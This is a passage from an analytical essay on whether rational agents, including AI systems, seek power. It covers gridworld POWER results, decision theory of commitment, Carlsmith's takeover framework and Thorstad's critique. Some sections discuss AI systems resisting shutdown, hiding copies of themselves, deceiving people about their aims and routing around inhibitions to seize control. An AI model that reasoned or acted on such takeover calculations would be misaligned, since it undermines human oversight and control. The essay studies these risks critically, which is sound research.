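At this stage the agents could pass through each other, so they did not compete for space, but each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions. The human could not know where the AI would step next, so the more squares the AI could move to, the less sure the human could be of the result of its own move. In one position, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction. A rough calculation gives almost the same figures. If the human can reach four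 squares, its best choice is worth about 0.67 on average when the AI can reach three squares and about 0.65 when the AI can reach four.

So the human lost control here, but the AI was not taking anything from it. The result also depends on assuming that both agents care about the same things. If the human had cared only about its own square, the AI's position would have made no difference to it. The assumption is fairly reasonable, since people care what happens to the rivers, cities and air that an AI system might change.

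Harris and Suo then barred the agents from occupying the same square. This slightly reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, from −0.54 to −0.45, because both were worse off when they stood in each other's way. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI now had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from blocking the exit. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9, since only an agent that looked far enough ahead could benefit from the trap.

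An agent with a random goal thus gained from being able to confine another agent toward which it had no hostility. But a real person who kept getting stuck in a corridor would learn to avoid it, whereas the simulated human could not learn after the AI arrived. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on examples, not as a systematic study.

### What would it mean for people to lose power?

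Since power to do things and power over others are different, people can also lose power in different ways. Bales distinguishes three.

Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over someone. He includes "illegitimate" because some people have power over others without disempowering them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides who trains when and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and he does it for their benefit. Some philosophers think one person dominates another merely by being able to control her at will, even if he never does. Bales thinks sufficiently capable and widespread AI systems would very probably dominate people in this weaker sense, so he concentrates on whether they would actually use their control.

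Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, having friends and doing something worthwhile. It can happen without anyone in command, as when a drought incapacitates a village.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. If it happened, neither voters nor a human dictator would decide that direction. Bales imagines people keeping most of the earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation of their own. People might live very well and still have no say in nearly everything that happened. He leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment, because that depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be.

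People do not necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it. Convergent goals concern the power to do things, while only power over others always means that someone else loses. Bales is sceptical that AI systems will seek power insatiably, but he considers what would follow if they gained a great deal of it.

### From an AI system's gain to people's loss

An AI system might want to control people for their labour. This reason applies only to systems strong enough to control people but not so strong that they could do the work better themselves, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. If abilities grow gradually, AI systems will probably pass through this zone, but Bales allows that it might not exist, since any system able to control humanity might already have no use for human labour. A system in the zone might also find it cheaper to pay people than to force them, in which case people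 would be employees, perhaps quite well-off ones.

A system might instead want to prevent interference, such as people switching it off or building a competitor. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, claims that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. If so, disempowering humanity would be a convergent instrumental goal, a claim that Tarsney thinks still needs investigating. The hide-and-seek agents and the trap in the maze make it believable that an agent can gain by restricting others, but how far a system would restrict people depends on what they could do to it. Bales points out that it might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

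Bales applies the Goldilocks zone here as well, because people would pose little threat to a sufficiently advanced system. This seems less convincing than his point about labour. Even if human soldiers posed no threat to such a system, another machine that people could build might, and the system would have reason to stop them from building it for as long as they had the means to try.

Force also has drawbacks for AI systems, because people would fight back with whatever systems they still controlled and might ally with some AI systems against others. Trade can make war less attractive to nations by giving each of them more to lose, and the same might be true of AI systems and people. Bales cites economists who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many others can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one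 partner. If there were many AI systems, people could find allies among them, but the systems would also have more trading partners and need people less.

People can lose power even if no system is interested in them, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of an agent that takes resources from a region it does not care about. A machine's projects might also make the world hard to live in. Bales notes that this route has no Goldilocks zone, because it does not matter whether people are useful or dangerous to the machine. The machine also does not need power over people in Dahl's sense, since it does not have to get them to do anything. The claim that power is useful for nearly any goal supports this route most directly, because it is about resources and abilities, which the machine would be gathering.

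How much people would lose to an AI system depends on how many resources its goal requires. Bales compares a program that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute with one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means. The first needs very few resources, whereas the second could always use more. He calls these goals narrowly and broadly scoped, respectively, and regards it as an open question whether training will produce broadly scoped ones. Modest goals are not a complete safeguard, because very many systems that each take a little could strip an area as locusts do. But an AI system that invents a better way of mining might increase the supply for everyone. And even a system whose goal has no limit might not take the earth's resources if people had weapons that made taking them too risky.

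How the system gets its resources matters, and so does how it uses them. A system that obtained all its money honestly could still use it to gain control of people or cover farmland with solar panels.

People might also lose their influence even if no AI system tries to gain power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and culture serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do these jobs more cheaply, each firm or government has reason to use them, and the people it no longer needs have less say in what it does.

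If people do 90 per cent of a country's work, for example, a one-day strike by all of them stops 90 per cent of that day's work. If AI systems do 95 per cent of the work, the same strike stops only 5 per cent. The workers still have the right to strike, and nobody has disobeyed them or taken anything from them, but by Dahl's measure their power over the government has shrunk. Voting would still give them some influence, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect the changes in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another, because those with economic power can use it to shape laws and opinions.

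This could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked, and the argument for it doesn't assume anything about what most agents would find useful. Preventing AI systems from seeking power would therefore not be enough to prevent it. People would also have to keep some way of influencing institutions that no longer depended on their work.

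## When does a rational agent give up options?

A rational agent may give up an option because keeping it uses resources, because other people would act differently if the agent had it, or because the agent's later self might misuse it. People who sign leases, make binding promises or pay to keep temptation out of the house are therefore not necessarily making a mistake. Agents also give up options by acting, since an option achieves nothing until somebody takes it, and taking one usually means losing others. If an extra option uses no resources, the agent's aims are stable and the world does not respond to the agent, the option never hurts, because the agent can ignore it. The formal results about larger sets of options rest on this fact.

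### What is waiting worth?

Some decisions are irreversible, such as building over a stretch of wild land. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how irreversibility should affect the decision to build when the benefits are uncertain.

Suppose a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. If the owner builds now, she gains 80 or loses 40, an average gain of 20. If she will know the project's worth by next year, she can wait and build only if it is 180. She then gains 80 half the time and nothing the other half, an average gain of 40. So the option to wait is worth 20.

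Arrow and Fisher called this extra amount quasi-option value. In the form that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives it, it is

E[max(B, P)] − max(E[B], E[P])

Here B is the benefit of having the project, P is the benefit of leaving the land alone, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn. The first term is her average benefit if she learns the truth before choosing, and the second is her average benefit if she must choose beforehand. In the example these terms are 40 and 20. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts. Fisher showed that the same formula describes a firm deciding when to build a factory. The firm's right to postpone is like a call option, which lets the holder buy a share later at a fixed price.

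Fisher stresses that postponing a project has value only if the owner learns something by waiting, however irreversible the project is. There is some evidence that people who expect to learn behave as the theory recommends. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) had subjects choose a portfolio and then make an investment decision. They found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position.

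Now suppose the owner loses 30 of income by waiting. Waiting is worth 40 − 30 = 10 and building now is still worth 20, so she should build now. She should wait only if the lost income is less than 20.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, used this distinction to correct the economist A. M. Freeman, who had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. In the example, quasi-option value is still 20 after we count the lost income, because the owner would still decide better with the information than without it. Freeman had confused this value with the net advantage of waiting over building, which is 10 − 20 = −10. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and that one then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs in the usual way. They never claimed that people should always put off irreversible acts.

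Waiting also loses its advantage if the owner can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Suppose the owner of our project would learn nothing by waiting, but could discover the project's worth by building a trial section for 10. The trial gives her 40 − 10 = 30 on average, which is better than either building everything now or doing nothing. If the trial cost more than 20, she should build everything at once. Fisher and Hanemann thought that people can usually reduce uncertainty about the environment without developing it. For example, a biologist can study whether the plants in a forest have medical uses without anyone clearing the forest.

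### When others respond

An agent dealing only with nature gives up an option only when keeping it takes too many resources, but an agent dealing with other people may give one up even when keeping it takes none. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the paradox that the power to constrain an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers, a woman and a man, race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The table gives her result first and his second.

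| | He swerves | He drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| She drives straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, but neither knows what the other will do. If they are equally placed, the only stable solution is for each to drive straight with a probability of 10 per cent. Against such an opponent, swerving gives an average of −0.1, and so does driving straight (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), so neither driver can do better by changing.

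Now suppose she pulls out her steering wheel and throws it out the window where he can see it. She can no longer swerve, so he can choose only between −10 and −1. He swerves, and she gets +1 instead of −0.1. She does better without the option to swerve, even though keeping it required nothing from her.

According to Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment works only if it is observable and irreversible. If the other driver does not see her throw the wheel away, he will behave as he would have anyway. If he then drives straight one time in ten, her average payoff is −0.1, as before. If he drives straight one time in five, it is −1.2, whereas swerving would have given her −0.2. If he knows that she has a spare wheel under the seat, he has no reason to give way.

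Both drivers may also throw out their wheels at the same moment and crash. Suppose she thinks he will do so with probability q. If she throws out hers, she gets 1 − 11q on average. If she keeps it, she gets −1 when he commits and −0.1 when he does not, which averages −0.1 − 0.9q. Committing is better only while q is below about 11 per cent. Schelling described the same danger between bargainers who write to each other. Each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can back down. He noticed that this favours a person whom others know they cannot reach, because no message can stop her from committing.

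Most of Schelling's examples concern bargaining. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with somebody else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now lose him $4,000, so he would rather not buy, and the seller can see this. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

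The seller can respond by finding the third party and offering a small sum to cancel the bet. Committing to terms the other side cannot accept prevents a deal. If the seller cannot accept less than $17,000, the sale falls through, although both would have gained at any price between $17,000 and $20,000.

Being unable to do something can also protect people from threats. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks, which the manager cannot open at night, and lorries with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm. A secret ballot makes it pointless to threaten a voter, since she cannot prove how she voted, and it stops her from selling her vote for the same reason. In these cases people never had the option, so they don't need to give it up at a critical moment.

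An agent might even give up its ability to think clearly. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all either way, to avoid leaving witnesses. He takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational, and urges the robber to carry on. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. The man might hurt his own family before the drug wears off, but that risk is much smaller than the risk that the robber will kill them. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Clear judgement usually helps an agent get what it wants, but here the robber could have used the man's judgement against him.

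### When one's later self cannot be trusted

An agent may itself be the one most likely to misuse its options later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his men to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he asked to be freed, then stopped their ears with wax. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster took him as the model of a rational person who expects to become less rational.

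The economist Robert Strotz had studied the same problem in 1955. His agent's preferences change predictably with time. Suppose a woman values anything she must wait for at half its worth, whether the wait is a day or a month. Offered 100 euros today or 150 tomorrow, she takes the 100, because tomorrow's 150 is worth only 75 to her. But if she chooses a month in advance, she must wait for both sums, so they are worth 50 and 75 to her and she prefers the larger one. When the month has passed, she will change her mind. If she foresees this, she would like to make the choice now and be unable to revise it.

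Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offered a different explanation, in which the agent's preferences never change. Gul and Pesendorfer were familiar with experiments that show reversals like the one above, but they thought that people can also resist temptation, and that resisting has a cost. In their example, a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but at noon she will crave a hamburger. They value a menu A by the formula

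U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima run over the dishes on the menu. The function u measures how much she wants a dish in the morning, and v measures how much it tempts her at noon. She picks the dish x with the highest sum of the two, and pays a cost for the pull of the most tempting dish y.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 4. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. If both are on the menu, she picks the vegetarian dish, because 10 is more than 8, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value to 10 − 4 = 6. She would therefore give up anything worth less than 4 to eat at a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. If the hamburger's v were 8 instead of 4, she would give in, and a menu with both dishes would be worth 4, the same as the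 hamburger alone.

This contradicts Kreps's assumption that a person never considers a menu worse than a part of it. Gul and Pesendorfer assume instead that if one menu is better than another, the two combined rank somewhere between them. They allow that temptation might work differently, and that the combined menu could be worse than either if, for instance, tempting dishes are harder to resist together than separately.

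In Strotz's model, the woman will pay to remove an option only if she expects to choose it, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's she will pay to remove even one that she would resist. In Strotz's model, the smaller menu makes her better off by her morning preferences and worse off by her noon preferences, and nothing in the model determines which should count. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, she has only one set of preferences, so the smaller menu makes her better off.

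A person who binds herself loses the benefits of flexibility, so she may have reasons both for and against doing it. Suppose the woman who may open a bakery can lock up her savings for a year. If she keeps them within reach, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will waste 1,000 euros, an expected loss of 400. If she locks them up, there is a 10 per cent chance that her roof will leak and that the delay in repairing it will cost her 3,000 euros, an expected loss of 300. She should lock them up. If the chance of a leak were 15 per cent, the expected loss from locking them up would be 450 euros, and she should keep them within reach.

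### Promises

Threats and commitments help an agent get its way against someone, while a promise helps two people do something that neither would risk otherwise. Schelling pointed out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which he called the power to accept a commitment. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that could not be sued would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because others could not force it to keep its promises.

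A case from Parfit shows what can happen to an agent who cannot give up an option. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward to drive him home, but he cannot pay until they arrive. He can't lie without giving himself away, and he knows that he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying. He therefore knows that he will not pay, the driver can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert.

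Suppose the ride is worth 1,000 euros to the man, the reward is 200, and the trip costs the driver 50. If the driver could rely on the man to pay, the man would end up 800 euros better off and the driver 150. Because the driver can't, neither gains anything. The man misses out because he has the option of keeping his 200 euros when he gets home, so he would be glad to give up that option.

Parfit argues that the man in the desert cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding so is in his interest, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. When the man reaches home, his reason for the decision will be gone. Before he meets the driver, he needs to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

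Some philosophers argue that if it is rational to become trustworthy, it must also be rational to pay for the ride when the time comes. Parfit thinks this does not follow. A man with a fatal illness might be happier if a hypnotist convinced him that he was healthy, but the belief would still be false. Similarly, the belief that one ought to keep costly promises may be useful whether or not it is true. On Parfit's view, someone who aims only at his own good has reason to become a person who pays, even though paying remains irrational for him. A resolute agent, which sticks to its plans, would get the ride without having to change in this way.

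The same difficulty arises in larger groups. Each member may gain if everyone keeps an agreement but lose a little by keeping it himself. The others will exclude anyone they know to be purely self-interested. Parfit notes that such a person might do best by appearing trustworthy and cheating in secret. Actually being trustworthy is clearly better only if people can detect one another's real intentions, and most of us can't hide ours completely.

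People who cannot change their characters can often arrange things so that they need less trust. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first has to trust the other. But if they split the gift into many small ones and take turns, neither risks more than one small payment, and each has a reason to keep giving, because the other will stop if he stops. The method fails when the exchange happens only once and cannot be divided, as in the desert. It also fails for Schelling's kidnapper, who would like to release his victim but cannot be sure that she won't go to the police. She also wants a way to bind herself, and Schelling suggests that, if all else fails, she might do something shameful in front of him, so that he could expose her if she talked.

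### Options have to be used

In the cases so far, the agent gives up an option in order to save money, influence others or control itself. An agent with none of these reasons would still have to give up options to achieve anything. A woman with enough money to open a bakery, get a degree or move to her sister's town does none of these while the money stays in the bank.

In an earlier example, the plan that fits the agent's taste had a utility of 9 and each of the others 3. Suppose these are yearly figures, she has ten years to live, and a year at home without a plan is worth 2. She will discover her taste at the end of the first year. If she picks a plan now, she can expect 5 a year, or 50 in total. If she waits a year and then picks the plan she wants, she gets 2 + 9 × 9 = 83, so she should wait. After that she has nothing more to learn, and every further year of waiting lowers her total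 by 7. If she waits for six years, her total is 48, less than the 50 she could expect from choosing at random on the first day.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, argues that delay is better than action only if we expect to decide better later or expect the action to become more beneficial. It adds that delay often gradually reduces the total benefit, and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. If the woman keeps all her plans open, she may lose some of them anyway, for example because another baker takes the shop.

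Collecting more options before choosing is also worthwhile only up to a point. With the random rewards between 0 and 1 used earlier to illustrate POWER, each new outcome adds less to the expected best reward than the one before. If finding each further outcome reduces the agent's reward by 0.02, the agent does best to stop at six, because a seventh would add only about 0.018.

An agent that gathers power for ever and never uses it does badly by its own standard. The philosopher John Pollock described a wine that improves every day, without limit. An immortal owner always does better to drink it tomorrow than today, but if she follows this reasoning every day, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any day. The policy of always waiting is a mistake even though no single decision to wait is. In practice, owners die and wine spoils, so real agents have to choose sooner. Only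 an agent that wants power for its own sake, as a final goal, could gather it for ever without failing.

### When is a commitment a gain in power?

The example of the driver who throws away her steering wheel is consistent with the claim that power is useful for nearly any goal. By throwing the wheel away, she can ensure that the other driver swerves, which she could not do with it in place. A removable wheel therefore gives her more power than a welded one, even though she uses that power by giving up the ability to steer. A buyer who can place a binding bet and a traveller who can make a promise that others believe are more powerful in the same way. Ropes likewise let Ulysses hear the Sirens and live. With wax in his own ears he would have survived without hearing them, and with neither wax nor ropes he would have heard them and drowned.

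Cases in which a rational agent gives up options are consistent with the claim that power is a general means, as long as we measure power before the agent commits, by the outcomes the agent can bring about given how other people will respond. But they refute the idea that having more available actions is always better. A bank manager who can open the vault at night has one more action than a manager who cannot, but a robber can force him to open it, so he has less power to keep the money safe.

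The ability to commit oneself is useful to people with very different aims, which keeps redescription from going so far that it makes the claim trivial. A stranger who doesn't know what a trader deals in can guess that she will want to be able to sign enforceable contracts, but not which ones she will sign, since each serves some aims at the expense of others.

Temptation is harder to reconcile with the claim that power is a general means. Ulysses gains power over his later self when he arranges to be tied to the mast, much as the woman who refuses the drug keeps control of what she will later want. But Gul and Pesendorfer's diner pays to keep a hamburger off the menu even though she would never have eaten it, and no other person is involved. We can still save the claim by counting "lunch without a craving" as an outcome that the longer menu takes away. However, an observer who doesn't know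 what tempts her can't tell which menu she would want. The claim is therefore less useful for predicting the behavior of creatures with cravings than that of agents with stable aims and no temptations.

The claim that power is a common instrumental goal has limits, because keeping options open can mean giving up something else, and agents must use their options to get what they want. The owner who builds today because waiting would forfeit 30 of income loses a real ability to make a better decision next year. Her choice reduces her power, however it is described, because the option was useful to her but worth less than the income. The stranger who knew nothing of the bakery could rightly predict that the woman would protect her savings, but he would have to know what she wanted to predict when she would spend them.

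## When would a rational agent decline to seek power?

A rational agent may decline to seek more power, even if it would help with nearly anything the agent wants. The attempt can fail, and an agent with good prospects may lose more by trying than it can expect to gain.

### What chance of success makes trying worthwhile?

Imagine a general who is deciding whether to seize control of his country. Let a successful coup have a utility of 1 for him and a failed one 0, and let B be the utility of staying loyal. If his chance of success is p, trying has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. He should try only if p is greater than B.

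A general with a 90 per cent chance of seizing power should still decline to try if he values staying loyal highly enough. Suppose ruling is worth 1 to him and a failed coup is worth 0. If he enjoys his post and looks forward to his pension, staying loyal may be worth 0.95, so he should not attempt a coup. If he expects the government to imprison him next month, staying loyal may be worth only 0.2, and he should attempt one even with a 25 per cent chance of success. In both cases he would rather rule than not, so the usefulness of power does not by itself determine whether he should seek it.

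B measures where the alternative lies between failure and success, so it depends on both how well the agent does without power and how much more it could get with it. Consider a program that wants paperclips and can make a million lawfully. Seizing the world's factories would let it make a trillion, but if it tried and failed it would make none. If each paperclip is worth as much to the program as the last, B is one millionth, and the program should try even if its chance of success is only one in 100,000. Now suppose n paperclips are worth n / (n + 1,000), so that each extra one matters less. The lawful million is then worth 0.999 and the trillion almost exactly 1, so the program should refrain unless its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. Both versions of the program always prefer more paperclips and would do better with the factories.

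### Carlsmith's framework

In 2024 Carlsmith set out what must be true for an AI system to rationally try to take over the world. He chose takeover as the extreme case, but thought the same framework covers milder behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving people. He assumed that the system weighs outcomes roughly as an expected utility maximiser does and judges its own chances fairly accurately.

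Some of his conditions concern planning. The system must be able to search for plans, choose among them and carry one out, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from planning. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan without choosing its answer for the effects it will have. The system must also stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day but doesn't go.

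Finally, an agent must consider a takeover plan before it can choose one. Someone fetching a friend a coffee never thinks of conquering the world to make sure she gets it, and she would dismiss the idea if she did. Carlsmith contrasts her with a man without a conscience who has never thought of robbing his elderly neighbour, although he would gain from it. The man is making a mistake by his own standards, so his neighbour is safe only until he thinks of it.

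Other conditions for seeking power concern the system's goals. At least part of what it wants must be an outcome in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to happen and be of use. A system that has to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. Carlsmith considers the time requirement a weak point in older arguments, which often assume that a system would care about the whole future of the universe. People who want a machine to make money over the next year have reason to give it goals that reach a year ahead, but this does not give them reason to make it care about the whole future.

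A system that meets all these conditions will still try only if its incentives favour trying. Carlsmith divides the incentives into five factors. The general's decision can illustrate them if we write his condition for trying as

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

The subtraction is a simplification, because Carlsmith gives no formula and warns that the system's attitudes to the goal and to the steps toward it may interact in complicated ways. In the example, the left side is initially 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62. This exceeds 0.5, so the general tries. Any single change in the last column would stop him.

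| Factor | Meaning | Starting value | Value that would stop him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover (B) | How good his best peaceful alternative is | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Ambition (A) | How good the country he would then rule is, by his standards | 1 | 0.8 |
| Inhibition (I) | How much he dislikes what he would have to do on the way to success | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of success (p) | How likely his best plan is to work | 0.8 | 0.7 |
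| Aversion to failure (F) | How bad a failed attempt would be (lower is worse) | −0.5 | −1.2 |

Whether a rational agent seeks power depends on the kind of takeover available to it. A person might want to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom if it were handed to them, but not if they could win it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI system that needed allies with different aims would also have to share what it won, so success would be worth less to it.

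An inhibition can keep an agent from seeking power that would be useful to it, much as a moral rule can keep someone from robbing a bank even though they want the money. Carlsmith distinguishes inhibitions that an agent endorses, such as a policy of honesty, from those it would remove if it could, such as a phobia it considers irrational. The difference could matter a great deal for a system able to modify itself, since it might remove the inhibitions it doesn't endorse.

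People can influence several of the factors. For instance, they could make the peaceful alternative better for the system, which Carlsmith thinks they may also have moral reasons to do. In essays from 2025, he divided the ways of preventing a takeover into shaping what a system wants and limiting its options.

### If takeover is easy

Carlsmith used the framework to restate the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's writings. On this argument, developers will build systems that meet the conditions about planning and goals because customers want machines that can run a company or design an experiment. Some of these systems will be able to take over the world very easily, by many routes. Most goals will give such a system at least a slight preference for a world it controls.

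The number of routes matters because a system with more routes is more likely to find one that its inhibitions don't block. If designers gave the system a firm rule against killing people, it could look for a route that did not break the rule as the system understood it. For example, it might design another machine without the rule. Its aversion to failure would hardly restrain it either, because it would almost certainly succeed.

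In the formula, p is then close to 1 and I is close to 0, so the system should try whenever A is greater than B, however small the difference. This explains Bostrom's example of a machine tasked with making at least one paperclip that takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows that Bostrom assumed a takeover attempt would have almost no downside. If the machine is already 99.9 per cent sure that its paperclip exists, and attempting a takeover carries a 1 per cent risk that people will switch off the machine and destroy the paperclip, it should not try.

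A rational agent might not prefer to take over the world even when takeover is easy. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with his family and also to make one paperclip. World domination would make him surer of the paperclip, but he would have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction. Defenders of the argument that rational agents would seek power can answer that a sufficiently powerful agent could conquer the world without losing any time with his family. Carlsmith objects that each such answer assumes still greater powers.

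With a weaker system, all five factors matter, and its routes to takeover are easier to block. If it could take over only by hacking data centres and lying to people, even a fairly crude aversion to hacking and lying might stop it. Carlsmith admits that his 2021 report passed over such details too quickly.

He does not conclude that the danger is small. If a system could take over easily by many routes, he would find the situation extremely scary. But weaker systems will come first, and people could use their work to prepare for stronger ones, so it matters what would lead the weaker ones to try to take over. He is more hopeful about preventing any single system from becoming that dominant than about preventing several systems with different aims from taking over together.

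One reader of the framework thought that AI systems would usually do better by selling their labour and growing rich within the law, because war destroys much of what the winner hoped to gain and everybody with something to lose, including other AI systems, would resist a conqueror. In Carlsmith's terms, B is high and p is low. Another reader replied that modern humans and Neanderthals had the same reasons to live in peace, yet the Neanderthals died out. The lawful route also wouldn't reassure anyone who worries about people losing control by any means, since lawfully earned wealth can buy control too.

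### Why do most people not seek great power?

In 2021, Carlsmith considered a related objection. Most people want safety, food and shelter, but we associate seeking power beyond that with unusual greed or ambition. If people can plan and understand the world without becoming conquerors, perhaps planning is not what makes an agent dangerous. Carlsmith cited the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into ruthless conquistadors, and gave women as an example of intelligence without that trait.

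Carlsmith agreed that planning alone does not produce power-seeking. An agent's behaviour depends on its abilities, aims and circumstances together. Most people are about as capable as those around them, live under laws, and object to much of what they would have to do to gain power. Nearly everyone goes after power when it is easy to get, as with the billion-dollar cheque across the street. He also thought that people without these restraints are dangerous.

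His later framework separates these restraints. A person's chance of success is low because other people are about as capable. Laws make failure worse, moral scruples act as inhibitions, and many people have lives they would not want to risk. An AI system might have some of these restraints and lack others. A system with hidden copies of itself might have less to fear from getting caught than a human conspirator does, but careful training might give it firmer scruples than most people have.

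Another objection is that people seek power only because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems do not share that history. Carlsmith replied that the argument rests on how useful power is to an agent with the wrong objectives, not on human behaviour. But he took seriously the point that developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to produce agents that don't seek power, and may find it fairly easy.

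### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad thinks that the usual arguments for catastrophe prove less than they need to. To the two claims about things such as power that he found in Bostrom's thesis, he adds a third:

- Goal Realization: they would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
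- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

His refusal to rob a bank shows how much the claims differ. He assumes that he would get away with it, so neither a low chance of success nor fear of prison explains the refusal. His concern for other people and the law is what Carlsmith calls an inhibition.

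Concern for others is harder for a capable agent to get around than a list of forbidden acts, provided that the agent recognises harm when it causes it. If a much more capable Thorstad's only scruple were a rule against robbing banks, he could look for a fraud that did not count as robbery. But he also cares about the people who would lose their money, and a fraud would harm them too.

According to the argument from misalignment, the most common informal case for the third claim, people will soon use many AI systems with undesirable goals, and such systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that goals can be undesirable to different degrees. A system that valued green tea drinking slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires systems that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that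 value something else so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm.

Defenders can point to cases where training went wrong. When researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible, and which gives every living person tumours in order to test its drugs.

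Thorstad thinks that such examples depend on simple systems or on goals stated too literally. Language models learn from text about nearly every area of human life and understand ordinary moral judgements well. He asked GPT-4o, a chat model OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible research. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, because its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected collecting keys and leaving the chests shut.

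These answers are good evidence against Russell's scenario, in which the machine fails to see what people meant, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do. In the same paper, Thorstad remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by announcing its plans. If 10 per cent of systems had such aims, and 95 per cent of those systems and 99 per cent of the harmless ones denied having them, a denial would reduce the probability that a system was dangerous only from 10 to 9.6 per cent.

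A system can also know what is wrong without caring about it, as an embezzler does. Thorstad drew this distinction in an earlier draft, writing that people must argue, rather than simply assume, that superintelligent agents would lack moral motivation. That is fair, but people cannot assume that the agents would have it either, and a chat about tumours tests understanding far more than motivation. Better evidence would come from what systems do when they act on their own, which the next section covers.

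The same draft describes what critics call the wise fool problem, which is that many arguments treat machines as wise enough to overthrow humanity against active resistance, yet too foolish to understand the reasons not to. This is a problem only for arguments in which the machine misunderstands those reasons, because a machine that understood them and was unmoved would not be foolish by its own standards.

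### Do the theorems support the third claim?

Thorstad finds the mathematical arguments no more successful. Turner and colleagues argued that most agents would avoid shutdown. He thinks this bears on a later step in the case for catastrophe, because resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not stop a system already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it began trying. He had also objected that the theorems may cover only threats that designers could easily fix, as his Dreamland example was meant to show.

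Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad accepts that a reason to avoid shutdown would support the third claim if disempowering humanity were the only way to do so. But a system might see an easier way, such as hiding a copy of itself or remaining too useful to switch off. Whether it would also try to disempower humanity depends on how much safer that would make it and how much it would risk.

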